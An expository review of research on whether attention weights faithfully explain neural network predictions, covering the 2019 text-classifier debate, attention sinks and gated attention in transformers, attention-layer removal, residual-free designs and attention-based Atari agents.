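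According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), the philosophers Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) take a more radical position in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*. They argue that a causal explanation requires the possibility of a surgical intervention, and that one can't intervene on attention while keeping all other variables the same. But such an intervention is possible for a single output of these text classifiers, because shuffling the attention weights leaves the value vectors unchanged and affects only z and the output. The objection is stronger for training, when the weights and vectors influence each other, and for networks in which one attention layer feeds the next.

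The other argument is that the existence of an alternative doesn't make the original map wrong. Attention provides an explanation, in their words, "not *the* explanation", and a binary classifier on IMDb reduces 179 positions, on average, to one number, so many sets of weights can give the same result. The 179 weights must sum to one and give the same score, and these two conditions leave 177 degrees of freedom, which supports the argument. Even network A, whose output depends heavily on its weights, gives the same score of 1.3 with weights of 0.65, 0.35 and 0. Finding an alternative map by search is therefore weak evidence that the weights are irrelevant.

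This argument doesn't explain the shuffling results, because the shuffles were random, not chosen to preserve the score. When 100 random shuffles of very uneven weights typically leave the score unchanged, the readings are probably close together, or the network is so confident that the differences between them don't show in the probability. The argument also doesn't justify the usual interpretation of an attention map. If weight on "waste" and weight on "was" give the same prediction, the original map still accurately records where the weight went, but the reason for the prediction lies in the readings, which neither map shows.

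Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace had no baseline for how much attention maps vary anyway, so they retrained the network from eight different random starting points. The maps for SST, a set of sentences with sentiment labels, were surprisingly stable. The maps for patients without diabetes varied a great deal, so it is less impressive that a search found very different maps there. But if a map changes with the random starting point while the predictions stay equally good, a doctor might reasonably wonder why the network produced this map and not another. Each map could still be faithful to its own network, because retraining also changes the encoder.

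### Do the learned weights contain anything useful?

Their remaining experiments tested whether learned weights are useful. One was the retraining with uniform weights, which they ran on six datasets. In another, they replaced the recurrent encoder with a small network that processes each word separately, and combined its outputs using weights from various sources. The table gives the F1 scores.

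| Dataset | Recurrent, learned weights | Recurrent, uniform weights | Word by word, uniform weights | Word by word, its own learned weights | Word by word, weights from the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 |
| Anemia (acute or chronic) | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 |
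| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Attention was almost dispensable for the two news datasets and for SST, less so for IMDb, and clearly useful for the hospital records, perhaps because those records run to about 2,000 words. A plain average over 2,000 positions dilutes a single mention of insulin unless the encoder carries that information across many positions.

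The last column is the best evidence in favour of attention. Weights from the recurrent network helped a classifier that can't mix words, and helped it more than the weights it learned itself. The recurrent network's weights therefore contain information about which words are useful, and mixing had not made them arbitrary. Wiegreffe and Pinter claim only that this satisfies "a certain sense of explainability".

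There are two problems with going further: weights can be useful even if the original output didn't depend on them, and the recurrent network had processed the entire review before it assigned them. If a review contains both "great" and "bad", a network that has already classified it as negative could put its weight on "bad", which would pass that classification on to the word-by-word classifier. This might help explain how the word-by-word classifier slightly outperformed the full recurrent network on IMDb.

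Their final experiment met their own demand for an alternative that a network actually produces. They trained a second network, parameters and all, to match the first one's outputs while making its attention weights as different as possible, by minimising

difference in output − λ × difference in attention weights

where λ sets how much the second goal counts. On IMDb the second network reached an F1 of 0.905 with an average divergence of 0.615, not far from the maximum of 0.69. On diabetes, an average divergence of 0.409 cost nothing, but at 0.646 the F1 fell to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated how easily one can manipulate the weights, since a trained network has to satisfy all texts at once. In their example, the search put all the weight of one review on a single arbitrary word, while the second network kept several words above 0.1.

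Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the second network's weights to the word-by-word classifier, and its F1 on IMDb was 0.700, far below the 0.863 it achieved with uniform weights. They count this in favour of ordinary attention, because the alternative weights lack something that the learned ones contain. Yet the network that produced these weights was as accurate as the original, even though it put its weight on positions whose own words were poor evidence. Its encoder must therefore have brought evidence to those positions from elsewhere. This is a very clear case of mixing, although it took special training to produce.

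The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that alternative maps exist for some tasks, which is a reason for caution for anyone who wants a single faithful explanation of an output. In their summary in AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), they recommend testing each task and model separately instead of assuming one answer fits all. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) draws much the same lesson from Jain and Wallace, that seeing an attention pattern doesn't show that the computation needed it, so one has to intervene on a component to learn what it does.

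Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, asked instead whether attention identifies the most informative vectors, regardless of which words they correspond to. They estimated how much information the vectors at each attention rank carry about the network's output. For recurrent encoders with the scoring function used in most of these experiments, vectors with heavier weights were consistently more informative, except where the weights were nearly equal. This is encouraging but partly expected, since a heavily weighted vector makes up most of z, and the output is computed from z. The result also doesn't help us infer which words mattered from which vectors did.

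### Dispensable but not unused

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, changed the weights both before and after training, on the same datasets. The table shows BLEU for translation and accuracy in per cent for all other tasks. The last three columns give the change.

| Dataset and task | Learned weights | Retrained with uniform weights | Uniform weights imposed after training | Weights shuffled after training |
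|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, sentiment | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Yelp, review rating | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| AG News, topic | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| SNLI, relation between two sentences | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| CNN, question answering | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Multi30k, translation | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

On IMDb, attention was dispensable but still used. A network trained with uniform weights from the start lost only 0.8 points, presumably because its encoder compensated, as network A's did when retrained. The network trained with attention had a net loss of 6.3 points when it could no longer use its learned weights, which means that at least 63 of every 1,000 predictions changed. On AG News, attention was nearly dispensable and nearly unused.

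These numbers also partly reconcile the two sides. The network's verdict on most film reviews stays the same under uniform or shuffled weights, which fits the small median changes that Jain and Wallace reported. The weights were decisive for the minority of reviews whose verdict changes. Wiegreffe and Pinter's retraining test alone would make the IMDb network look much less dependent on its attention than it was.

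### Why the two-text results don't show that attention is faithful

Vashishth and colleagues conclude more broadly that attention is a poor explanation in tasks with a single text, because there it is only a gate that multiplies each position. They argue that it does reflect the reasoning behind the output in tasks with two texts, where uniform weights hurt performance so much. Their theoretical argument is weak, because the layer computes the same kind of weighted sum in both cases, and a gate can be decisive or irrelevant depending on the vectors it multiplies.

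The empirical half rests largely on results like the one for SNLI. Each example in this dataset consists of two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the network must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Retraining the network with uniform attention weights reduced its accuracy from 75.7% to 33.9%. That is about chance level, since by Jain and Wallace's count of the test set, always giving the same answer would score between 32.8% and 34.3%.

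The architecture explains why. According to the equations in the paper, one recurrent encoder turns the premise into value vectors v_1, …, v_n, and a separate one turns the hypothesis into a single vector q. The rest is

e_i = c · tanh(W_1 v_i + W_2 q)

z = a_1 v_1 + … + a_n v_n

where c, W_1 and W_2 are learned parameters, the weights a_i come from the scores e_i by softmax, and the classifier sees only z. The hypothesis appears in the scores and nowhere else. Once the weights are uniform, z is the plain average of the premise vectors and q has dropped out entirely. The network then has to say how the premise relates to a sentence it has no access to, and no amount of retraining can help.

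The experiment therefore cut the only channel between the hypothesis and the output. Accuracy would have fallen to chance whether the attention map marked the relevant words or encoded the hypothesis in some arbitrary way. Vashishth and colleagues tested a variant in which the hypothesis encoder starts from the final state of the premise encoder. Its accuracy also fell to 33.9%, as expected if q carries more information but still affects the output only through the weights.

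An example gives a stronger reason to distrust this network's attention maps. Take the premise "A man plays a guitar on a stage" with two hypotheses, "A man plays an instrument" and "A man plays a piano". The premise implies the first and contradicts the second. A person asked to mark the important word in the premise would choose "guitar" both times. But if the network gave the premise the same weights both times, z and the network's answer would also be the same. To get both right, the network has to weight the premise differently for each hypothesis, and the classifier has to be able to determine the relation from that difference.

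This is a leak through the weights, meaning that the choice of weights itself carries information to the output, beyond the content they select. In an extreme case, the network could put its weight on the first word for "implies" and on the last word for "contradicts", provided that the encoder marked those positions in a way the classifier could distinguish. The output would then depend completely on attention, but the attention map would reveal nothing about which words mattered. Nothing suggests that the real networks went this far, but the drop to chance can't rule it out. A fairer test would also give q directly to the classifier and then retrain with uniform weights. The resulting loss of accuracy would measure the value of selecting words from the premise.

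Jain and Wallace's rankings give little support to the idea that attention becomes faithful when a task involves two texts. On SNLI, the agreement between attention and gradients was 0.36 to 0.42, about the same as for film reviews. On the CNN questions, where imposing uniform weights lowered the score by 55.9 points, attention's agreement with gradients was only 0.20, and its agreement with the effects of deleting words one at a time was 0.16. Jain and Wallace admit that these measures are imperfect standards, and long articles full of irrelevant words may lower them. Still, agreement was no higher on these tasks than for sentiment, although one would expect it to be if dependence on the weights made attention maps faithful.

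Vashishth and colleagues have better evidence from bAbI, a set of questions about simple stories. Annotators judged the three most heavily weighted words relevant to the prediction in 98.5% of 100 examples. Shuffling the weights in another 100 reduced the network's accuracy to 24%, whereas accuracy on IMDb was still 84% after shuffling. The annotators were judging plausibility, but question answering leaves less room for a code than SNLI. The answer is one of the entities in the text, so a natural way to produce it is to select the position that names it, while no word in an SNLI premise means "contradicts".

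Translation is a cleaner case, because the source sentence still reaches the decoder as an average when the weights are uniform. Retraining on Multi30k with uniform weights lowered the BLEU score from 31.3 to 20.9. The remaining score shows that the decoder was still receiving information from the source, so the loss reflects the value of focusing on different source words at different steps. *The elephant in the interpretability room* warns that findings from text classification may not carry over to tasks like translation. But it also cites a 2019 study by Ding and colleagues, which found that even in translation, other measures of each source word's influence matched words to their translations better than the attention weights did.

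## How does a transformer leave its attention unused?

The text classifiers in the 2019 dispute computed one weighted sum and derived the label from it. A transformer computes many weighted sums and can bypass each one. They are produced by heads. A head is a single attention computation with its own scores, weights and value vectors, and it produces a weighted sum for every position in the text. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 16,128 heads, 128 in each of its 126 layers, according to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025).

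### A bypass within each position

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector x_i for the token at each position i. Every layer updates these vectors in two steps. Leaving out some rescaling, they are

x_i ← x_i + attention_i(x_1, …, x_n)

x_i ← x_i + MLP(x_i)

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each position separately. The "x_i +" in both steps is the residual connection.

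By the path test, attention in a transformer is mandatory only for moving information between positions. The residual connection bypasses attention, so attention is optional for whatever the network already has at position i. If we delete the attention terms in all layers, every position still gets an output, but that output depends only on the position's own token. Barbero and colleagues note that attention is the only mechanism in a transformer that mixes information between tokens.

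Attention is mandatory only for the stack of layers as a whole, not for any one layer. To continue "The capital of France is", a language model computes the next token from the vector at the last position. That vector starts out as a representation of "is". Information about France can reach it only through attention, but it needs to be moved there just once, and Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers where this could happen.

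In a small experiment, *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) trained three transformers, each with 12 layers and one head per layer, to look up values in a list of pairs. Each transformer solved the task with four heads, though three would have been enough. Most of the other heads did no useful computation, but they still produced attention maps like any other head. The three networks also learned very different circuits, apart from the first useful head.

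### Why a softmax head cannot switch itself off

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined the 144 attention heads of BERT, a transformer trained to guess missing words. Some heads had a recognisable function. In one, direct objects put the most weight on their verbs 86.8% of the time, while always choosing the word at the best fixed distance would have been right 40.0% of the time.

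This head should ideally add zero at a word such as "of", which isn't a direct object. But softmax weights sum to one, so the head has to return a weighted average of the value vectors. That average can be close to zero if the vectors cancel out, which would have to happen anew for every sentence, or if most of the weight goes to a vector that is itself close to zero. The second way is much simpler, as long as every text contains a token that can serve this purpose.

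BERT's texts do contain one, a separator token that marks the end of each passage. Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to separators, whereas an even spread would have given the two separators in a text about 1/64 between them. In the direct-object head, words that weren't nouns put most of their weight on separators. Clark and colleagues suggested that weight on a separator is a "no-op", an instruction to do nothing. They doubted that separators collect a summary of the passage for other positions to pick up, because separators put over 90% of their own weight on separators and so could hardly be collecting anything.

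The idea requires separators to have small value vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues measured this in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). Position j contributes a_ij f(x_j) to the head's result at position i, where a_ij is the attention weight and f(x_j) is the value vector after the head's final linear transformation. They compared the lengths of these products with the weights alone and found that separators had large weights but made small contributions. Across heads and texts, the weight on a separator and the length of its f(x_j) had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06.

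This example uses invented numbers for one head. The vector x_i has a length of 10. The head is idle when the current word is "of" and active when it is the direct object "book".

| Position | Length of f(x_j) | Weight, idle | Contribution, idle | Weight, active | Contribution, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| separator | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| "wrote" | 2 | 0.06 | 0.120 | 0.90 | 1.800 |
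| "the" | 1 | 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| total, at most | | 1.00 | 0.178 | 1.00 | 1.851 |

When idle, the head changes x_i by less than 2% of its length, compared with up to 19% when active. In the idle case, the separator gets 90% of the attention weight but supplies about a tenth of what the head adds. Most of what the head adds comes from "wrote", which would look almost blank on an attention map.

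Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT's common words also had short vectors, though separators are the extreme case. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, but between its rarity and its weight it was only 0.06. BERT was therefore reducing the influence of common words in a way that the weights don't show. In a German-to-English transformer, matching words across the two languages by the length of a_ij f(x_j) was also more accurate than matching them by weight.

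A vector's length is also an imperfect measure of how much a position contributes. A long vector can point in a direction that the later layers hardly respond to, and two long vectors can cancel each other. But a position whose vector is close to zero can't contribute much content, which is why length is so informative about separators.

### The weight matters even though the content doesn't

Language models that write text from left to right usually have no separator to use in this way, but they can use the first token instead. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that the first few tokens received a surprisingly large share of the attention, whatever those tokens were, and named them attention sinks. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reported that the first token received 52% of all attention in GPT2-Medium, an older language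 model.

Deleting the sink can make a model's predictions much worse. Xiao and colleagues in effect deleted it when they let Llama-2-13B see only the most recent 1,024 tokens of a long book. The model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing among, was 5,158 (lower is better). When they kept the first four tokens of the book along with the most recent 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

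The worked example shows how both can be true. If we delete the separator in the idle case, softmax redistributes its weight among the other words. "Wrote" goes from 0.06 to 0.6 and "the" from 0.04 to 0.4, so the head now adds up to 1.6, compared with less than 0.2 before. A head that isn't needed at this word now interferes, adding almost as much as it does when it is needed. In a large model, the same would happen in thousands of heads at once.

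This also qualifies a piece of evidence from Clark and colleagues. They computed how much BERT's error would respond to a small change in each attention weight, and from layer 5 upwards the response was very small for separators. They concluded that more or less attention to separators makes little difference to the output. But this gradient varies one weight while holding the others fixed, and softmax makes the weights sum to one, so any weight taken from a separator must be added to other tokens. The gradient confirms that separators contribute little content, but it doesn't show whether the network needs the weight to be there.

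So a head that puts its weight on a sink isn't strictly leaving its attention unused, because the weight keeps the head's output close to zero and moving it would change that output. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that a model may depend on its first token even where some of the heads that attend to it are expendable. Removing an idle head changes little because its output is close to zero, but removing the token makes all the idle heads active.

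A network's dependence on sinks comes from how it was trained. Barbero and colleagues trained small language models on texts that all began with the same marker. Removing the marker after training raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. In models trained without a fixed marker, the first token served as the sink, whatever it was. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that masking the main sinks does little harm to models that write by repeatedly filling in masked text, and that these sinks move from step to step.

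### What produces the sinks?

Xiao and colleagues attributed attention sinks to the rule that the weights must sum to one. Gu, Pang and colleagues tested this in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) by training small language models with different kinds of attention. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 0.3 of its weight on average. With ordinary softmax attention, 18% of heads had a sink.

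In one variant, Gu and colleagues gave every head an extra position that belonged to no token and had a value vector of zero. 73% of heads then had a sink at the extra position and none had one at the first token, while the loss was practically unchanged (3.72 against 3.73). When they gave the extra position a long fixed vector instead, the sinks returned to the first token. In another variant, they replaced softmax with separate sigmoid scores, which lie between 0 and 1 but need not sum to one, and only 0.4% of heads had sinks. When they made the sigmoid scores sum to one, the share rose to 30%. A billion-parameter model with unconstrained sigmoid scores also had almost no sinks and was only slightly less accurate than one with softmax.

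These experiments are good evidence that sinks are a workaround for heads having no built-in way to turn off. About four times as many heads used the extra position as had used the first token, so some heads that appear active in an ordinary model may only lack a convenient way to do nothing.

The first token is a convenient place for unused attention because every later position can see it. A network can also recognise it without being told its position, because the first token can attend only to itself. The first attention layer therefore returns the token's own value vector, whereas later tokens get a mixture. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this layer already separates first tokens from all others. This separation fails when a text keeps repeating one word, since a mixture of identical vectors is the same as the first one. The repeated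 words then attract about as much attention in the middle layers as the first token normally does. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys (the vectors that other positions score against) point in a direction that gives high scores, and that its value vectors are unusually short.

Barbero and colleagues argue that many heads stay idle because each active head mixes information between positions, and too much mixing makes the positions hard to tell apart. They changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B from "greatest" to "best" and found that the effect spread much further when they removed the marker at the beginning. Removing the marker also damages the model's performance in general, which weakens this evidence. Their training runs are more convincing. With the total amount of text held constant, models trained on passages of 128 tokens had hardly any sinks, and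 models trained on longer passages had many. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads giving more than 0.8 of their weight to the first token was 46% in the smallest model, 73% in the middle one and 78% in the largest.

That last figure doesn't mean that 78% of the heads are useless, since an average over some prompts can miss a head that is rarely active. For example, one head in Gemma 7B's first layer responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise puts its weight on the first token. In a text without apostrophes, it would appear completely inactive.

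### Heads with an off switch

If heads need a way to do nothing, designers can provide one openly. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's result by a gate:

gated result = result × σ(W x_i)

Here x_i is the rescaled vector at the current position, W is a matrix of learned parameters, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In the main version, each of the 128 numbers in a head's result has its own gate. The table compares variants on a model with 15 billion parameters.

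| Gate | Average gate value | Share of attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| one for each number in a head's result | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| one for each head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| the same gates for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| on the value vectors, before averaging | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| learned, but the same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
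| unable to go below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The sinks disappear only if a gate can close almost completely, for one head at a time, depending on the current token. A gate on the value vectors depends instead on the token that supplies the information, so it can't turn a head off when the current token is "of" and leave it on when it is "book". A gate that always stays above 0.5 can't turn any head off, and the sink returns almost in full. All the gates lowered perplexity somewhat, but Qiu and colleagues attribute part of that to the extra nonlinearity rather than to the ability to turn heads off.

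*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) repeated the comparison and found the same pattern. Gates that depended on the current vector eliminated the sinks if each head or each number had its own gate, but fixed gates did not. The paper describes an ordinary sink as a "learned gate", which fits Gu and colleagues' experiments well. *A Statistical Theory of Gated Attention* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that gated attention needs far fewer training examples than ordinary attention to learn the same components.

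OpenAI took a different route with its open-weight models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every head has a learned number b in the denominator of its softmax, which lets it "pay no attention to any tokens":

a_i = exp(e_i) / (exp(b) + exp(e_1) + … + exp(e_n))

Suppose b is 4, so that exp(b) is about 55. If three positions all have a score of 0, each gets a weight of 0.017, and the head returns about a twentieth of a normal average. If one score rises to 7, that position gets a weight of 0.95. The value of b is the same for every input, but the total weight varies because the scores depend on the tokens. The total equals σ(s − b), where s is the logarithm of exp(e_1) + … + exp(e_n), so the design contains a gate that the scores control.

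Xiao and colleagues had already tried a version with a fixed 1 in place of exp(b), an idea they credit to a 2023 proposal by Miller. Their small model still depended on the first tokens of the text. Its perplexity was about 18 with those tokens and over 29,000 without them. A fixed 1 may be too small. If a thousand tokens have scores around zero, their exponentials add up to about a thousand, so they would still receive 99.9% of the head's weight. A learned b can grow until exp(b) takes a significant share.

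In half of the layers in OpenAI's models, each position can attend only to a window of 128 tokens. Later in a text, the first token falls outside that window and can't serve as a sink, so a built-in alternative may be particularly useful in these layers.

### Are the maps easier to read?

A bright stripe at the first token dominates the attention map of an ordinary language model and tells the reader very little about the text. Gates remove the stripe, which at first seems like an improvement. In one layer of Qiu and colleagues' model, gating cut the first token's share of attention from 83% to 4%.

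But the stripe was useful because it marked the idle heads. With a gate after the averaging step, the weights still sum to one even when the gate is almost closed. A head with a gate of 0.01 may put 0.9 of its weight on "France" and contribute almost nothing, yet its map looks the same as if the gate were wide open. Since the average gate value is about 0.12, this must be common. A reader who looks only at the weights may well be worse off than without the gate. Multiplying each weight by the gate and by the length of the value vector makes the map informative again.

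This is easier with one gate per head, because there is a single number to multiply by. Separate gates for each of 128 numbers could let through one aspect of the information about "France" and block another, and shading the word can't show that. Perplexity in the table is only slightly higher with the simpler gate, at 5.792 against 5.761.

OpenAI's design is easier to interpret because the off switch is part of the attention weights, so an idle head has a faint map. This holds only if the software that draws the map doesn't rescale the weights. Many displays scale the brightest cell to full colour, which would make an idle head look as active as a busy one. Even a correctly drawn map leaves out the value vectors, and a network could still use a token with a short value vector as a second sink.

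Qiu and colleagues measured where the attention weight went and how well the models performed. Showing that the gate made the attention maps more faithful would also require testing whether deleting the highlighted tokens changes the output more than it does without a gate. Designers are still looking for other ways to avoid sinks. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists threshold differential attention, which is described as sink-free in the title of its paper. The title of *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) claims a proof that ordinary softmax attention needs sinks for tasks that depend on a trigger. Such a proof would agree with the argument about averages, at least when the value vectors don't cancel.

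### How many attention layers can one remove?

If so many heads are idle much of the time, whole attention layers may be expendable. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) raised this possibility for pretrained transformers in general, and experiments with recent language models suggest that quite a few attention layers are expendable.

*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) describes a common procedure that compares the vectors entering and leaving each attention layer, then removes the layers where the two are most alike. When a layer is removed, the residual connection passes x_i through unchanged. The procedure tends to remove later layers first. The paper cites average accuracy over several tasks for the language models Mistral and LLaMA.

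| | Complete | 8 attention layers removed | 8 MLP layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.703 | 0.697 | 0.534 |
| LLaMA | 0.682 | 0.681 | 0.619 |

It also cites results in which Mistral's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed above 0.6 with up to 12 attention layers removed but fell below 0.3 with four MLP layers removed.

Such results don't add up to show that attention as a whole is dispensable. With eight layers removed, the remaining ones can still move information between positions. If several layers can each do the same job, the network can lose any one of them without harm, but not all of them. *Hopscotch* (2025) provides some evidence of this. It removed nine attention blocks from a language model, choosing them either from a single ranking or one at a time, with a new ranking after each removal. The average loss was 0.277 with the single ranking and 0.225 with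 repeated ranking, so how much a block matters depends on which others have already been removed.

Training a model from the start with fewer attention layers tests whether those layers were dispensable, not just unused after training. *ShishuLM* (2025) tried this with models of 125 and 350 million parameters. Leaving out the upper attention layers made the models worse. When extra MLP layers made up for the lost parameters, models with two thirds of the attention layers matched the original, but those with less than about half were significantly worse. Models larger than these small ones might tolerate losing a larger or smaller share of their attention layers.

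*Deconstructing Attention* (2025) kept all 24 layers of a model with 500 million parameters but simplified the attention in some of them. With a variant labeled RndEmbQK, the model performed about as well as the original even when only the last layer kept standard attention. With another simplification, the same arrangement performed very badly, with a perplexity above 400. How much standard attention a network can do without therefore depends a good deal on what replaces it.

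Deleting a whole attention layer can make its attention look more important to a prediction than it is. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the parameters of a small language model into components and traces how it predicts a closing angle bracket in one text. Removing all but one of the traced components of the third layer's attention output only lowered the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the last one, which acts like a constant offset, essentially destroyed the prediction. The paper suggests that later layers need this offset to keep their inputs at the usual size, and that it plays no sophisticated role in the computation. In the second layer, keeping only the offset wasn't enough, because an adversarial version of the test could then push the probability below 0.001.

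### What happens without the residual connection?

Since the residual connection lets heads be idle, one might try removing the connection to force a transformer to use its attention. The update becomes x_i ← attention_i(x_1, …, x_n), and even a token's own information has to pass through the attention weights.

A toy example shows the trouble with this. Suppose two tokens have single numbers as their vectors, 3 and 1, and each gives a weight of 0.7 to itself and 0.3 to the other. One layer of pure averaging turns them into 2.4 and 1.6. The difference shrinks from 2 to 0.8, and it shrinks by the same factor in each further layer. After five layers the tokens are at 2.01 and 1.99, a difference of 1% of their average. A residual connection adds each token's previous value to the result, so the first layer gives 3 + 2.4 = 5.4 and 1 + 1.6 = 2.6. After five such layers, the difference is still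 17% of the average. (The numbers grow, but real transformers rescale them.) If the head is idle, it adds nothing, and the tokens stay at 3 and 1.

*Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proved a general result of this kind. As Barbero and colleagues summarise this line of work, repeated attention without residual connections or nonlinear layers drives the vectors at all positions towards one another, which researchers call rank collapse. According to the 2021 paper's full title, the collapse is "doubly exponential" in depth, which is faster than in the toy example. A plausible reason is that real attention weights depend on the vectors. As the vectors become more alike, so do the scores, and the weights approach a plain average, which removes the remaining differences even faster.

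Barbero and colleagues say that complete collapse only really occurs in linear systems, whereas ordinary transformers have residual connections and nonlinear MLPs. A weaker effect occurs in real models, where the last tokens of a very long text can become hard to tell apart. They see sinks as a defence against this, because when a head is idle, only the residual connection carries x_i forward.

Rank collapse is also the worst outcome for an attention map, because it makes all positions interchangeable, as in network B. Removing the bypass makes attention mandatory at every layer, but in a deep network without other changes, it would also make the upper layers' weights irrelevant.

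A standard transformer trains poorly without its residual connections. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023) removed them from a transformer with 36 blocks, and the training loss got stuck at around 7.5. Deep transformers without residual connections did train when their attention layers were modified to preserve the signal better. But to match a standard transformer in the same number of training steps, the paper restored residual connections in a normalised form. In *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025), halving the strength of the residual connection slowed the training of a one-layer model, and removing it slowed training far more. Deeper models tested on SST also did worse without the connections at every depth. This comparison is less fair, because the models started from pretrained parameters that had presumably developed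 with the connections in place.

More recent work has narrowed the gap. According to *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026), Ji and colleagues (2026) achieved competitive results by carefully choosing the starting values for the attention weights, though very deep models remain difficult. The paper itself leaves out the residual connections because the numbers inside such networks are easier to store at low precision.

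The benefit of these designs for transparency is less obvious. A token's own information still has to be preserved through many layers, and without a residual connection this requires some heads to give much of their weight to the token's own position. The attention map then shows a bright diagonal, whereas in an ordinary transformer the information can bypass attention through the residual connection. The map therefore records the information's route more accurately. But much of the attention it shows would only be copying, and a reader would still need the value vectors to find out what else the layer added.

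## What happened when game-playing and driving networks were forced to use attention?

Mott and colleagues built Atari-playing networks in which the screen can influence the choice of action only through attention. The networks learn by reinforcement learning, which adjusts their parameters to increase a reward, here the points scored in a game. They played well even though they were forced to use attention. It is harder to tell whether the attention maps show what the networks relied on.

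### From the screen to an action

At each step the network chooses an action, which the game repeats for four frames. The computation goes as follows:

1. A "vision core" turns the screen into a grid of 27 by 20 positions with 128 numbers at each. It consists of convolutional layers followed by a recurrent layer, which keeps a memory at every position.
2. The network splits the 128 numbers into a key of 8 and a value vector of 120. It then adds the same 64 numbers to both, a fixed code for the position's place on the screen.
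3. An LSTM holds the network's memory of the game so far. From the LSTM's state after the previous step, a small network computes four queries.
4. The dot product of a query with each key gives a score for each position, and a softmax turns the 540 scores into attention weights. Four queries give four attention maps.
5. For each map, the network adds up the value vectors in proportion to their weights. Mott and colleagues call the result an answer.
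6. The LSTM receives the four answers, the four queries, the previous action and the previous reward. It then produces a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward.

The grid contains 69,120 numbers and the four answers only 736, so the network has to be selective. Because the sum discards the order of the positions, the LSTM can locate objects only by using the position code. A query that doesn't use the code can match an enemy anywhere, and the code in the answer then gives the enemy's location. A query that uses only the code returns whatever is at a given place. In the racing game Enduro, one map mostly followed other cars by their appearance, while another stayed on a fixed area in front of the player's car.

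The network computes the queries only from the LSTM's previous state. The queries also enter the LSTM directly, without passing through the weighted sum, so computing them from the current screen would let information about that screen bypass attention. Because they come from the previous state, they contain nothing about the current screen, and anything they contain about earlier screens passed through attention at earlier steps. The keys do come from the current screen, so information could still leak through the attention weights.

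Mott and colleagues also trained two versions without such queries on seven games. One used the same learned queries at every step, and the other weighted each position by the length of its key. The median score was 541.1% with the original design, 274.7% with fixed queries and 274.5% with key lengths, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%. The original design did best on five of the games, and all three scored the same on Enduro. On Seaquest, a submarine game, fixed queries scored 1,435.9% and the original design 28.2%, although it had scored 546.5% in the main experiment. Because the same design's results differed so much between experiments, the score on any single game is weak evidence.

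### Gains on some games and losses on others

Across all 57 games, the attention network had a median score of 407.1%, compared with 284.5% and 45.0% for two networks without attention. The weaker of these two included an LSTM and scored 2% on Pong, where the other two networks each scored 118%, so its training had probably failed on some games. The stronger one, which has no LSTM, is therefore the fairer comparison.

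| Game | Stronger network without attention | With attention |
|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 50.9% | 1,138.9% |
| Seaquest | 8.5% | 546.5% |
| Ms. Pacman | 195.9% | 442.8% |
| Breakout | 2,963.5% | 2,284.2% |
| Tennis | 307.4% | 0.7% |
| Chopper Command | 5,885.2% | 12.3% |

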